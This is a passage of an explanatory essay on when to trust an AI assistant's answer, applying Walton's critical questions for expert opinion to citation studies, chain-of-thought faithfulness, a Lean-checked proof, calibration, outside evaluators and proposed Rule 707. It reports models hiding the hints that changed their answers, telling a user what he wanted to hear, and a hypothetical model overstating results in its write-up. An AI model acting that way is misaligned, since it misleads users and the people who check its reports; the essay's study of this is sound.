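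Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web links instead. They counted a link as invented if it failed and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, ten models and research tools invented 3 to 13 per cent of their links. In a second set of questions, 17 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on health and medicine were dead, compared with 4 per cent in mathematics.

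Developers can largely fix this problem. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program for testing links, the share of links confirmed dead fell below 1 per cent. The man's four links are therefore likely to work, at least if his assistant has such a tool, but a working link shows only that the page exists.

### Whether the sources support the claim

A page can exist and be about the right subject without supporting the sentence that cites it. SourceCheckup, a 2025 project, tested medical answers for this problem. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that the project found valid links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even when the model had retrieved documents before answering.

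In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in 14 newer models, which wrote cited reports on a range of research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a relevant page. But the page supported the claim in only 39 per cent (GPT-5 Mini) to 77 per cent (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases.

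These figures may understate how well the models did. Another language model did the judging, and the researchers calibrated it by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its verdicts. They also treated a citation at the end of a passage as backing for every uncited sentence before it, although a writer may mean it to support only the last one. But the method was the same for every model, so it doesn't explain why some did twice as well as others.

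The models' citations got worse as they did more research. When the limit on searches and other tool uses rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their sources fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. On this evidence, a long list of sources is no reason to trust an answer more.

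In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC found similar faults in news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers. EBU (2025) reports that 31 per cent had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and that 45 per cent had at least one significant fault. According to the report by the EBU and BBC, 72 per cent of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25 per cent for each of the others.

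The journalists were well placed to notice when an answer misreported their own stories, though their employers also compete with AI assistants for an audience. The assistants were already improving, and ASIS reports significant faults in 37 per cent of answers to questions about BBC news, down from 51 per cent in the BBC's earlier study.

None of these studies gave people the same task, so they don't show that human experts cite more accurately. One comparison suggests the difference may be small. Human Progress quotes a *Nature* report in which GPT-5 with web access scored 55 per cent on open-ended computer science questions and human scientists scored 54 per cent. The score depended partly on how well citations supported the statements.

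The friend can check whether a page supports a claim by reading it. When many citations are bad, a few checks will usually reveal the problem. If six of an answer's ten citations support their claims and she picks three at random, all three will pass only one time in six. If nine of the ten support their claims, all three will pass 70 per cent of the time, so she could easily miss the bad one. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

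It is harder to judge whether the source is adequate. One of the man's links might lead to a genuine health service page stating that ibuprofen is safe for most adults with a headache. The page supports the sentence that cites it, but it isn't about people who take lithium. His friend may notice this because she knows about the lithium. She would be less likely to notice that a cited trial had included only patients with healthy kidneys.

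Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that connecting a model to documents makes it more convincing without adding to its knowledge. They worry that such systems may make mistakes, but also that they succeed by letting people skip evaluating the answers. The survey of ChatGPT users suggests that most people do skip this. But a link also lets anyone who wants to evaluate an answer do so, which is a real improvement over an answer with no sources.

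A good citation still doesn't show that the answer is based on the source, because some systems write the answer first and look for citations afterwards. This matters little to a friend who has read the official leaflet, because she can cite the leaflet instead of the assistant.

### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

Many assistants write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike reasons requested afterwards, this reasoning could have produced the answer, and researchers have tried to find out whether it did.

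A common way to test a model's stated reasoning is to add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again, adding that a Stanford professor favours a different option, chosen at random. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably changed its answer, and its stated reasoning should mention the professor.

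A model's stated reasoning often doesn't mention the hint that changed its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the new answer but no sign that a hint had prompted it.

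Both models are now old, and the rate varies. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews the research, including an experiment in which models trained to reason at length revealed such influences far more often than ordinary models did. That experiment used only one kind of hint, an opinion for the model to agree with. Another study in the review found that faithfulness, meaning how well the stated reasoning reflects what drove the answer, depends on the task as well as the model.

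*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* challenges the test, arguing that a model's working can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because any explanation leaves things out and an omission isn't a falsehood. A model may also mention the professor in a final check although his opinion made no difference. These are good reasons not to treat the percentages as a measure of dishonesty, but they don't help the friend much. If the assistant said yes because the man seemed to want a yes, omitting this from an otherwise accurate account leaves her without what she most needs to know.

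Researchers can test the working more directly by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or rewording it, then seeing whether the answer changes. If a mistake in one step leaves the answer unchanged, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. The man can't do this in a phone app, which may show him only a summary of the working.

His friend would therefore do better to treat the working as an argument than as a report of how the assistant reached its answer. She can check an argument without knowing how it was produced. If it multiplies a dose by a body weight, she can redo the calculation. If it relies on the claim that ibuprofen leaves lithium levels unchanged, she can look that up and find that the official drug information contradicts it. When she can't check a step, she has to take the assistant's word for it, and the other critical questions apply to that step as much as to an answer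 given without working.

A model's report of its own research may also exaggerate real evidence. Suppose a model tests a new way of training other models and finds that it produces a tenth of the gain of the best existing method, but calls the two methods comparable in its write-up. Its claim would be based on evidence but would overstate it. Human researchers oversell their work too, and in both cases a reader needs the measurements as well as the write-up.

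### A proof that a computer checked

Mathematics allows much stronger backing. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and has consequences for how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read carefully.

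Nobody had to read the whole proof, because it was written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Referees spent years on Hales's own 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and could say only that they were 99 per cent certain of it. He then led a project to have computers check the whole proof.

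Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, warns that "checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to, especially when an AI system wrote the code. A reader first has to check whether the formal statement matches the theorem. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed, though it would reject any proof of it.

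An expert can easily spot this mistake, but other mistakes would be harder to spot. The AI company Axiom announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its formal statement means, and the writer of the post had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Sometimes the formal statement is of a different result. OpenAI released 290 papers with Lean code in October, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Anyone who cited that code as proof of the main theorem would be making the error that Walton's opinion question is meant to catch, since what the source established doesn't imply A.

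The Riemann proof passed these tests within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct on four grounds:

- Experts had vetted the formal statement, which was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code is the one stated in Mathlib.
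- Several checking programs accepted the proof, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

Using several checkers guards against a fault in any one of them. Lean, for example, has had a bug that could in principle let a false proof through. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is consistent.

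Sutherland (2026) published a log of his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. One independent checker checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes. He ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so Anthropic models helped both to find the proof and to test it. The checkers are ordinary programs that anyone with a large enough computer can run, and other people ran them too, so the result doesn't depend on the assistant's report. If it did, Anthropic's part in both steps would be a serious weakness.

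### What is left for expert opinion

A mathematician who has read the formal statement and run the checkers accepts the Riemann hypothesis without relying on Claude's or Alpöge's word. She doesn't need to know Claude's track record, which version Alpöge used, or whether it tends to flatter its users. The basis of Claude's assertion doesn't matter either, because a proof reached by a lucky guess would be just as good. Mizrahi's claim that someone who has the evidence no longer relies on the expert is true in this case.

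Most people who believe the result haven't done any of this. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" even among mathematicians, who can't verify everything they use. A student who cites the Lean communities' certificate is making an argument from expert opinion, but the experts are people with a long record of judging formal proofs, and they claim that the proof passed certain tests. The other critical questions now apply to these experts instead of to Claude, and are easy to answer because anyone who doubts the certificate can repeat the tests.

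No computer can check in this way that ibuprofen is safe with lithium. The claim depends on what happens in people's bodies, so the evidence consists of measurements and case reports, and somebody has to judge how far they apply to a particular patient. The friend can read the leaflet, but she can't repeat the studies behind it. The less of the backing she can check, the more she needs to know about the source's expertise, field and trustworthiness. If all she has is the assistant's "yes", she needs to know about all three. If the man shows her the page the assistant relied on, most of her questions will be about whoever wrote it.

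### A reply to every objection

If the friend can't judge the evidence, she might try arguing with the assistant to see how well it answers her objections. Goldman recommends something like this for novices. Experts often support their claims with statements that a novice can't assess, but the novice can watch two experts argue and notice which one can answer the other's objections. He thinks this gives the novice some indirect reason to believe that expert.

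DuVall argues that this test reveals little about a language model, because a model can respond to any objection on almost any subject, whether or not the response is true. A human expert would probably keep quiet if she had no reply she could stand behind, so a reply is a sign that she knows the subject. Suppose, for illustration, that experts who are right can answer a hard objection 90 per cent of the time, and experts who are wrong 45 per cent. A good answer then doubles the odds that the expert is right. If a model produces an equally plausible answer 99 per cent of the time whether it is right or wrong, its answer leaves the odds unchanged.

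DuVall puts too much weight on speed. Goldman asked whether an expert can rebut an objection, and a fast reply may be a poor rebuttal. *SycEval* also found that models sometimes change their answers when challenged. But this mostly strengthens DuVall's conclusion, because a model may fluently defend a false claim or give up a true one, and a novice can't tell from the conversation when it has done either.

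A defender of the assistant could reply that it will at least answer when asked for evidence. A busy surgeon may have ten minutes for a patient and no time to find the trial behind her advice. An assistant will look for the trial at any hour, explain the technical terms and search for evidence on the other side, as often as the patient likes. This is a real advantage, and for someone who can't get an appointment it may be the only way to see any evidence.

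But it helps only if she uses it to get things she can check outside the conversation. Ten more paragraphs of explanation would give her no better reason to believe the answer. More sources may not help either, given how badly GPT-5.4's citations held up after long searches. The friend should ask for one sentence from the official information on lithium, with a link, and then open the page herself, where she would find the warning about ibuprofen. This would take about a minute.

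## Who must answer the questions, in debate and in court

Suppose the friend asks whether the assistant is reliable and the man replies, "Show me that it isn't." Under the sorting that Walton adopted in 2014, he may say this. Walton's own example of a sufficient answer is "Of course the expert is personally reliable", which would stand until the friend investigated the phone app and produced evidence against it.

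### Whether a machine gets the benefit of the doubt

Gordon and colleagues based this rule on ease of proof and access to the evidence. Their reasons work well for human experts, who have usually been screened before anybody cites them. An examining board has passed the pharmacist, an employer has hired her, and her customers have had years to complain. This screening removes many unreliable candidates, so a listener who presumes that she is reliable will usually be right.

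It is doubtful that this presumption carries over to an AI assistant. The argument for moving the burden to the proponent runs:

1. A listener may presume that a source is reliable only if something has already weeded out most of the unreliable sources of that kind.
2. Licences, employers and reputations do this for human experts.
3. Nothing comparable has weeded out AI systems, field by field, before people cite them.
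4. The proponent has better access to the evidence than the challenger, since he chose the system and knows which version he used and what he typed.
5. So the proponent should have to support the system's reliability once somebody questions it.

In Carneades's terms, reliability would become an assumption, like backup evidence, instead of an exception. This is an inference from the reasons behind the original sorting, which Walton and his colleagues worked out for human experts. They allowed for such a change by calling the sorting a policy choice that depends on the domain.

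Premise 3 is the easiest to dispute. Developers test their models and hold back the worst ones, and an assistant whose advice regularly poisoned people would soon be in the news. That justifies a weak presumption that a well-known assistant isn't hopeless on common questions, but not a presumption about lithium, because the developer has an interest in the result and may never have tested that subject. Premise 4 needs a qualification because the company, which has far better access to the evidence than the man or his friend, isn't taking part in their conversation. The man can at least look for what it or anyone else has published.

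Keeping reliability as an exception would also cause trouble for the man. In Walton's example, evidence that Bill lied in the past defeats Bill's argument, because a lie shows something about his character. An assistant that answers millions of questions has certainly got some of them wrong, and the friend could easily find an example online. If one error were enough to defeat the man's argument, nobody could ever cite an AI system. Otherwise, the friend needs an error rate, which she can't work out from a few examples, so it makes more sense to ask the proponent for it.

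### Whether this would block ordinary reliance

People ask AI assistants for the capital of Mongolia, or why the printer won't connect, and pass on the answers without questioning them. If asking "But is it reliable?" were enough to defeat such an appeal, a listener could defeat every one of them. A listener also doesn't usually demand test results from an encyclopedia before believing what it says about Mongolia.

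This is a serious objection, but an assumption needs support only when somebody questions it, and most people won't question an answer about the capital of Mongolia. One person can also meet this burden once for everybody. Suppose a pharmacist spends 50 hours checking 300 answers about drugs from one version of an AI system, at ten minutes each, and publishes the results. If 100,000 people then rely on that version for similar questions, she has spent less than two seconds per person. Her results cover only the version and kind of use she tested. Anyone can similarly point to the encyclopedia's long public record.

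The amount of support can also depend on what is at stake. Walton describes four standards of proof in Carneades, which its designers took from law:

- *Scintilla of evidence*: there is at least one applicable argument for the claim.
- *Preponderance of evidence*: the strongest argument for the claim also outweighs the strongest argument against it.
- *Clear and convincing evidence*: the strongest argument for the claim also exceeds a set threshold, and beats the other side by a set margin.
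- *Beyond reasonable doubt*: the strongest argument against the claim must also fall below a low threshold.

A film recommendation needs only a scintilla of evidence. The man should meet something like the clear and convincing standard for a tablet that could poison him. Suppose his listener gives the assistant's "yes" a weight of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody has mentioned the official warning yet. His argument meets the preponderance standard because no argument opposes it, but it fails the clear and convincing standard if the threshold is 0.8. Once his friend adds the warning, with a weight of 0.9, his argument fails the preponderance standard too.

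Citing two more assistants at 0.6 each would not help him, because these standards compare only the strongest argument on each side. Walton admits that Carneades has no method yet for combining arguments that support each other. This is a defect when the arguments come from two geologists who examined a statue separately. But if three assistants have many errors in common, ignoring the extra two is probably more accurate than counting all three in full.

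### Asking the model about itself

The quickest way for the man to meet his burden would be to ask the assistant whether it is reliable about drugs. The judge in *Matter of Weber* asked Copilot whether it was reliable and got the answer "You bet".

Such an answer is circular. The friend needs to know that the assistant is reliable before she can accept what it says about lithium. If he supports its reliability with the assistant's own word, she also needs to know that it is reliable about its own reliability, which she has at least as much reason to doubt. Nearly any assistant would give the same reply. If, to use invented figures, 98 per cent of reliable systems and 95 per cent of unreliable ones would answer yes, a yes multiplies the odds that this one is reliable by only 1.03. A no would be stronger evidence, because an unreliable system would be two and a half times as likely as a reliable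 one to give it.

Asking the assistant how sure it is of a particular answer need not be circular. A model is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right, and likewise for other levels. If testers have confirmed this, the friend can treat the stated figure like an instrument reading, supported by the test results rather than by the model's own output.

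The evidence on chatbots' estimates of their own accuracy is discouraging. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, asked people and chatbots to predict how well they would do on tasks such as trivia and recognising drawings, then to estimate how well they had done. Both tended to be overconfident at first. People usually lowered their estimates after a poor performance, but the chatbots often did not. Google's Gemini predicted that it would recognise about 10 of 20 drawings, recognised fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated its score at about 14.

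Those models are old, but the newer ones that Kelly and colleagues tested still gave few warnings when they were wrong. A high figure may also partly reflect what the user typed, as Mammen and colleagues' experiment with hints suggests. However, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) reports that the probabilities inside the models distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than users did after reading the models' explanations. Longer explanations made users more confident without making the answers more accurate. Phone apps normally show the explanation but not the probabilities.

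Even perfect calibration may not help with a single question. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time and reports 80 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. The friend would want to know whether the model's confidence is lower on the questions it gets wrong. And if testers found that answers given with 95 per cent confidence were right only 80 per cent of the time, she should use the testers' figure rather than the assistant's.

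### Assessors from outside

Two companies have let outsiders examine their systems. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, much the same access as its own employees have. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

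This arrangement removes the circularity, because the assessors can see things that no user can and have reputations of their own to lose. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. The comparison is a little generous, since a bank examiner answers to a regulator and the bank can't refuse the examiner, whereas these companies chose whom to admit. Still, a report that a company can't veto is much better evidence than the company's own assurance.

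However, this evidence doesn't cover the subject the man needs it to. These organisations mostly study dangerous abilities, deception and how models work internally. If they found that a model deceived its users, the friend could raise that under the trustworthiness question. But even if they found nothing wrong, she wouldn't know how often the model misses a drug interaction.

Marchal and colleagues ask such systems for competence, falsifiable answers and virtuous behaviour, which covers more of what she needs. A hospital's pharmacists could test competence on drug questions without access to the model's internals. Anybody can check an answer that makes a definite claim and names its source. Good behaviour when nobody seems to be watching is harder to test from a phone, and METR's access would help with that.

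Whoever relies on outside assessors is citing human experts, so the friend may put Walton's questions to them as well. The questions eventually end, because the assessors have names, past work and colleagues who can say whether they are competent.

### Critical questions in a courtroom

American courts have had to settle who must answer such questions, because juries can't check most of what experts tell them. Godden and Walton (2006), in *Argument from Expert Opinion as Legal Evidence*, argue that the courts' tests for admitting an expert work like the critical questions. When a judge or an opponent raises a test, the party offering the expert has to meet it, and the court can exclude the opinion if the party fails. In their account, unlike Walton's later one, the person who asks a critical question never needs evidence for it.

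Courts have changed their tests for expert evidence. Early courts looked for success in the expert's trade, which a popular astrologer could show as well as an astronomer. A chatbot with many millions of users would pass that test easily. In *Frye* (1923), a court in Washington refused to admit evidence from an early lie detector based on blood pressure because the theory behind it had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. In *Daubert* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told judges to look at reliability more broadly, listing testability, error rate, peer review and general acceptance as factors to consider.

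Godden and Walton pair peer review with Walton's expertise question, general acceptance with his consistency question, and testability with his backup evidence question. They leave out the rate of error. That is understandable for human experts, since hardly anyone knows how often a particular engineer is wrong, but it is the most useful factor for an AI system.

The court in *Kumho Tire* (1999) added that expertise can come from experience alone, giving the example of a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart at a sniff. Godden and Walton conclude more generally that a proponent may reply by meeting the test, arguing that it doesn't apply to this kind of expertise, or arguing that other strengths outweigh the failure to meet it. If the friend complained that the assistant has no pharmacy degree, the man could fairly reply that a degree isn't relevant when somebody has tested the answers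 directly, but this reply wouldn't work if her complaint was that nobody had tested them.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now governs expert testimony in federal courts. Under its current text, the party offering the expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
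- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The wording on who must show this, and to what standard, dates from 2023. Before then, many courts had been leaving the requirements for juries to weigh, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judges and lawyers who draft changes to these rules. A judge who admits an opinion has found only that it meets the requirements, and the other side can still challenge it at trial by cross-examining the expert and calling its own expert.

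These courts, then, already examine a human expert's method in the way proposed above for machines. They rely heavily on cross-examination to test a witness's honesty, which works less well on a chatbot.

### The proposal for machine-generated evidence

Rule 702 also covers an expert who uses AI. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports that an expert in a lawsuit over millions of dollars had used ChatGPT to help create his report. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) noted that two state courts, in *Weber* and *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), found that similar evidence lacked general acceptance. The *Puloka* court excluded a video that a defence expert had enhanced with AI.

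The difficulty arises when no expert testifies. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives the abstract of an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who points out that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Like the man with the headache, the officer can repeat ChatGPT's output but can't answer questions about why anyone should believe it.

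In August 2025, the committee published its proposed solution, a new Rule 707. Under the rule, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same content would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

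Some critics saw no need for the proposed rule. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called it redundant. According to Williams's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026), the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered such evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. *Weber* and *Puloka* give this view some support, because in both cases a human expert presented the AI output and the court dealt with it under existing law. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

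Others objected to the wording. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supported the rule's goals, pointed out that a computer printout is literally "machine-generated evidence". It also feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A related worry was that the rule would let AI evidence in without a human expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the law professor Andrea Roth's reply that "the status quo already allows this".

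In *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), a Florida business lawyer made the more basic objection that the proposal rests on a flawed premise, because AI output is neither testimony nor human opinion. He may be right about the output, but a jury that hears "the system identified the defendant" will probably treat it much like an expert's opinion, and the risk of error is the same whatever lawyers call it. A witness at the January hearing made a better point when he told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that judges shouldn't have to adapt the vocabulary of human experts to models and algorithms.

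In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence, and requires reasonable notice to the other side. The proponent must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances". The definition of AI is still wide. It includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for objectives people have set, which would seem to cover a car's navigation system.

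The note attached to the draft lists factors for judges to consider. Many of them match Walton's questions, as Godden and Walton found with the older tests.

| Walton's question | Older test for a human expert | Nearest point in the 2026 draft for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Peer-reviewed work | Do validation studies show a low rate of error? |
| Field | Does this field produce reliable results? | Has anybody validated the system in circumstances like this case? |
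| Opinion | None needed, since the expert is in court | What records does the system keep, and can others reproduce the output? |
| Trustworthiness | Independent research, and the same care as in ordinary work | Have people independent of the developer evaluated it? |
| Consistency | General acceptance | None on the list, though an opponent may offer contrary evidence at trial |
| Backup evidence | Testability | Are the inputs sufficient, and does the training data suit this population? |

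Under the draft, a court should usually exclude the output of a system that nobody can explain. The proponent can overcome this by using an expert to show how the system was trained and, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. This exception is sensible because it is close to how a hatchery would defend its chick sexer, and because without something like it the rule would exclude nearly every language model.

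Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether, once a judge has admitted AI evidence, anyone can properly test it at trial with no expert to cross-examine. The committee shares the concern and suggests that judges warn juries not to assume that output is reliable because a machine produced it. An opponent does have one advantage over someone facing a human witness, because if the same version of the system is still available, she can ask it the question a hundred times in different words and show the jury how the answers vary.

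Bellin would use the hearsay rule instead. A witness generally can't tell the court what another person said, and Bellin would extend this to what an AI system "said". Existing exceptions would still let some statements in. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can do that with an AI process. This doesn't refute Bellin's proposal, which would change the definition of hearsay. But a party whose useful AI statement was excluded as hearsay couldn't get it admitted by calling the speaker, so a great deal would depend on the exceptions.

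The committee has put the burden the other way round in a separate draft on deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. A party who claims that a video is fake would first have to give evidence of fabrication, and only then would the other party have to show that the video is more likely than not genuine. In Carneades, the claim of fakery would be an exception. The committee reasons that nobody should have to prove at the outset that every recording is authentic. This presumption makes sense because most recordings are genuine. The committee has no similar reason to presume that an AI system's opinion on a new subject is reliable, so the two drafts are more consistent than they first appear.

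No version of Rule 707 is in force at the end of 2026. The committee decided in May not to send its redraft for comment, and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn about whether it needs a rule. Any version was by then more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. So there is still no rule specifically covering the officer who wants to tell a federal jury what ChatGPT concluded, though a judge may exclude his testimony on other grounds.

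### The headache argument, question by question

The man and his friend have no judge, but they can follow the same procedure. Suppose he now has a stronger case, because a hospital's pharmacists have tested his version of the assistant, with the same settings, on 300 dangerous pairs of drugs and 300 safe ones. The pharmacists asked neutral questions, and the assistant called only two of the dangerous pairs safe. Suppose also that he and his friend agree that he must support the assistant's reliability if she questions it.

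She first questions the assistant's expertise and asks why she should believe an app about drugs. He shows her the pharmacists' report, in which the assistant missed two of 300 pairs. This suggests that it wrongly clears fewer than about 2.5 per cent of such pairs, and she accepts that it knows a good deal about drug interactions.

"Did they test it on lithium?" she asks next. Twelve of the dangerous pairs included lithium, and the assistant warned about all twelve. Those twelve results alone would be consistent with an error rate of up to 22 per cent. But the assistant also did well across many other classes of drug, so she sets the field question aside for now.

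Then she asks what the assistant said. He hands over his ten conversations, in which it answered yes seven times and no three times. She points out that it gave both answers, and he replies that it mostly said yes. A split like that doesn't support the premise that the assistant asserts his claim, so the appeal fails here. She could stop, but he offers to claim only that the assistant usually says yes, and she agrees to continue with that.

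She notices in the conversations that he typed "Ibuprofen's fine with lithium, right?" every time. Her question about trustworthiness is therefore whether the assistant was telling him what he wanted to hear. The pharmacists' report can't help him, because the pharmacists asked neutrally. She opens ten new conversations with the same version of the assistant, asks in each whether someone on lithium can take ibuprofen, and gets a warning each time. That would be enough to defeat him even under Walton's original sorting, because she now has evidence of her own. He asks the assistant whether it was trying to please him. It apologises and says it always aims to be accurate, which she doesn't count as an answer.

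When she asks about other experts, he says, "Two other assistants agreed with me." He had asked them in the same hopeful words. She opens the official drug information and reads him the warning about ibuprofen. Until now she has only undercut his argument, but the warning rebuts it. With a drug like lithium, she would have done better to start with the warning.

All he has left is the assistant's three-paragraph explanation, with its four links. She asks which of the linked pages is about people who take lithium, and they look through them together. All four are about healthy adults with headaches. He has no evidence for his claim, so it fails on the last question too.

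She could now cite the same assistant against him, and her appeal would be much stronger than his. When the pharmacists tested it on neutral questions like hers, it gave the same answer all ten times, and that answer matches the official information. But she doesn't need to cite the assistant, because she has the official information in front of her. He puts the ibuprofen back in the cupboard and rings the pharmacist to ask what he can take instead.
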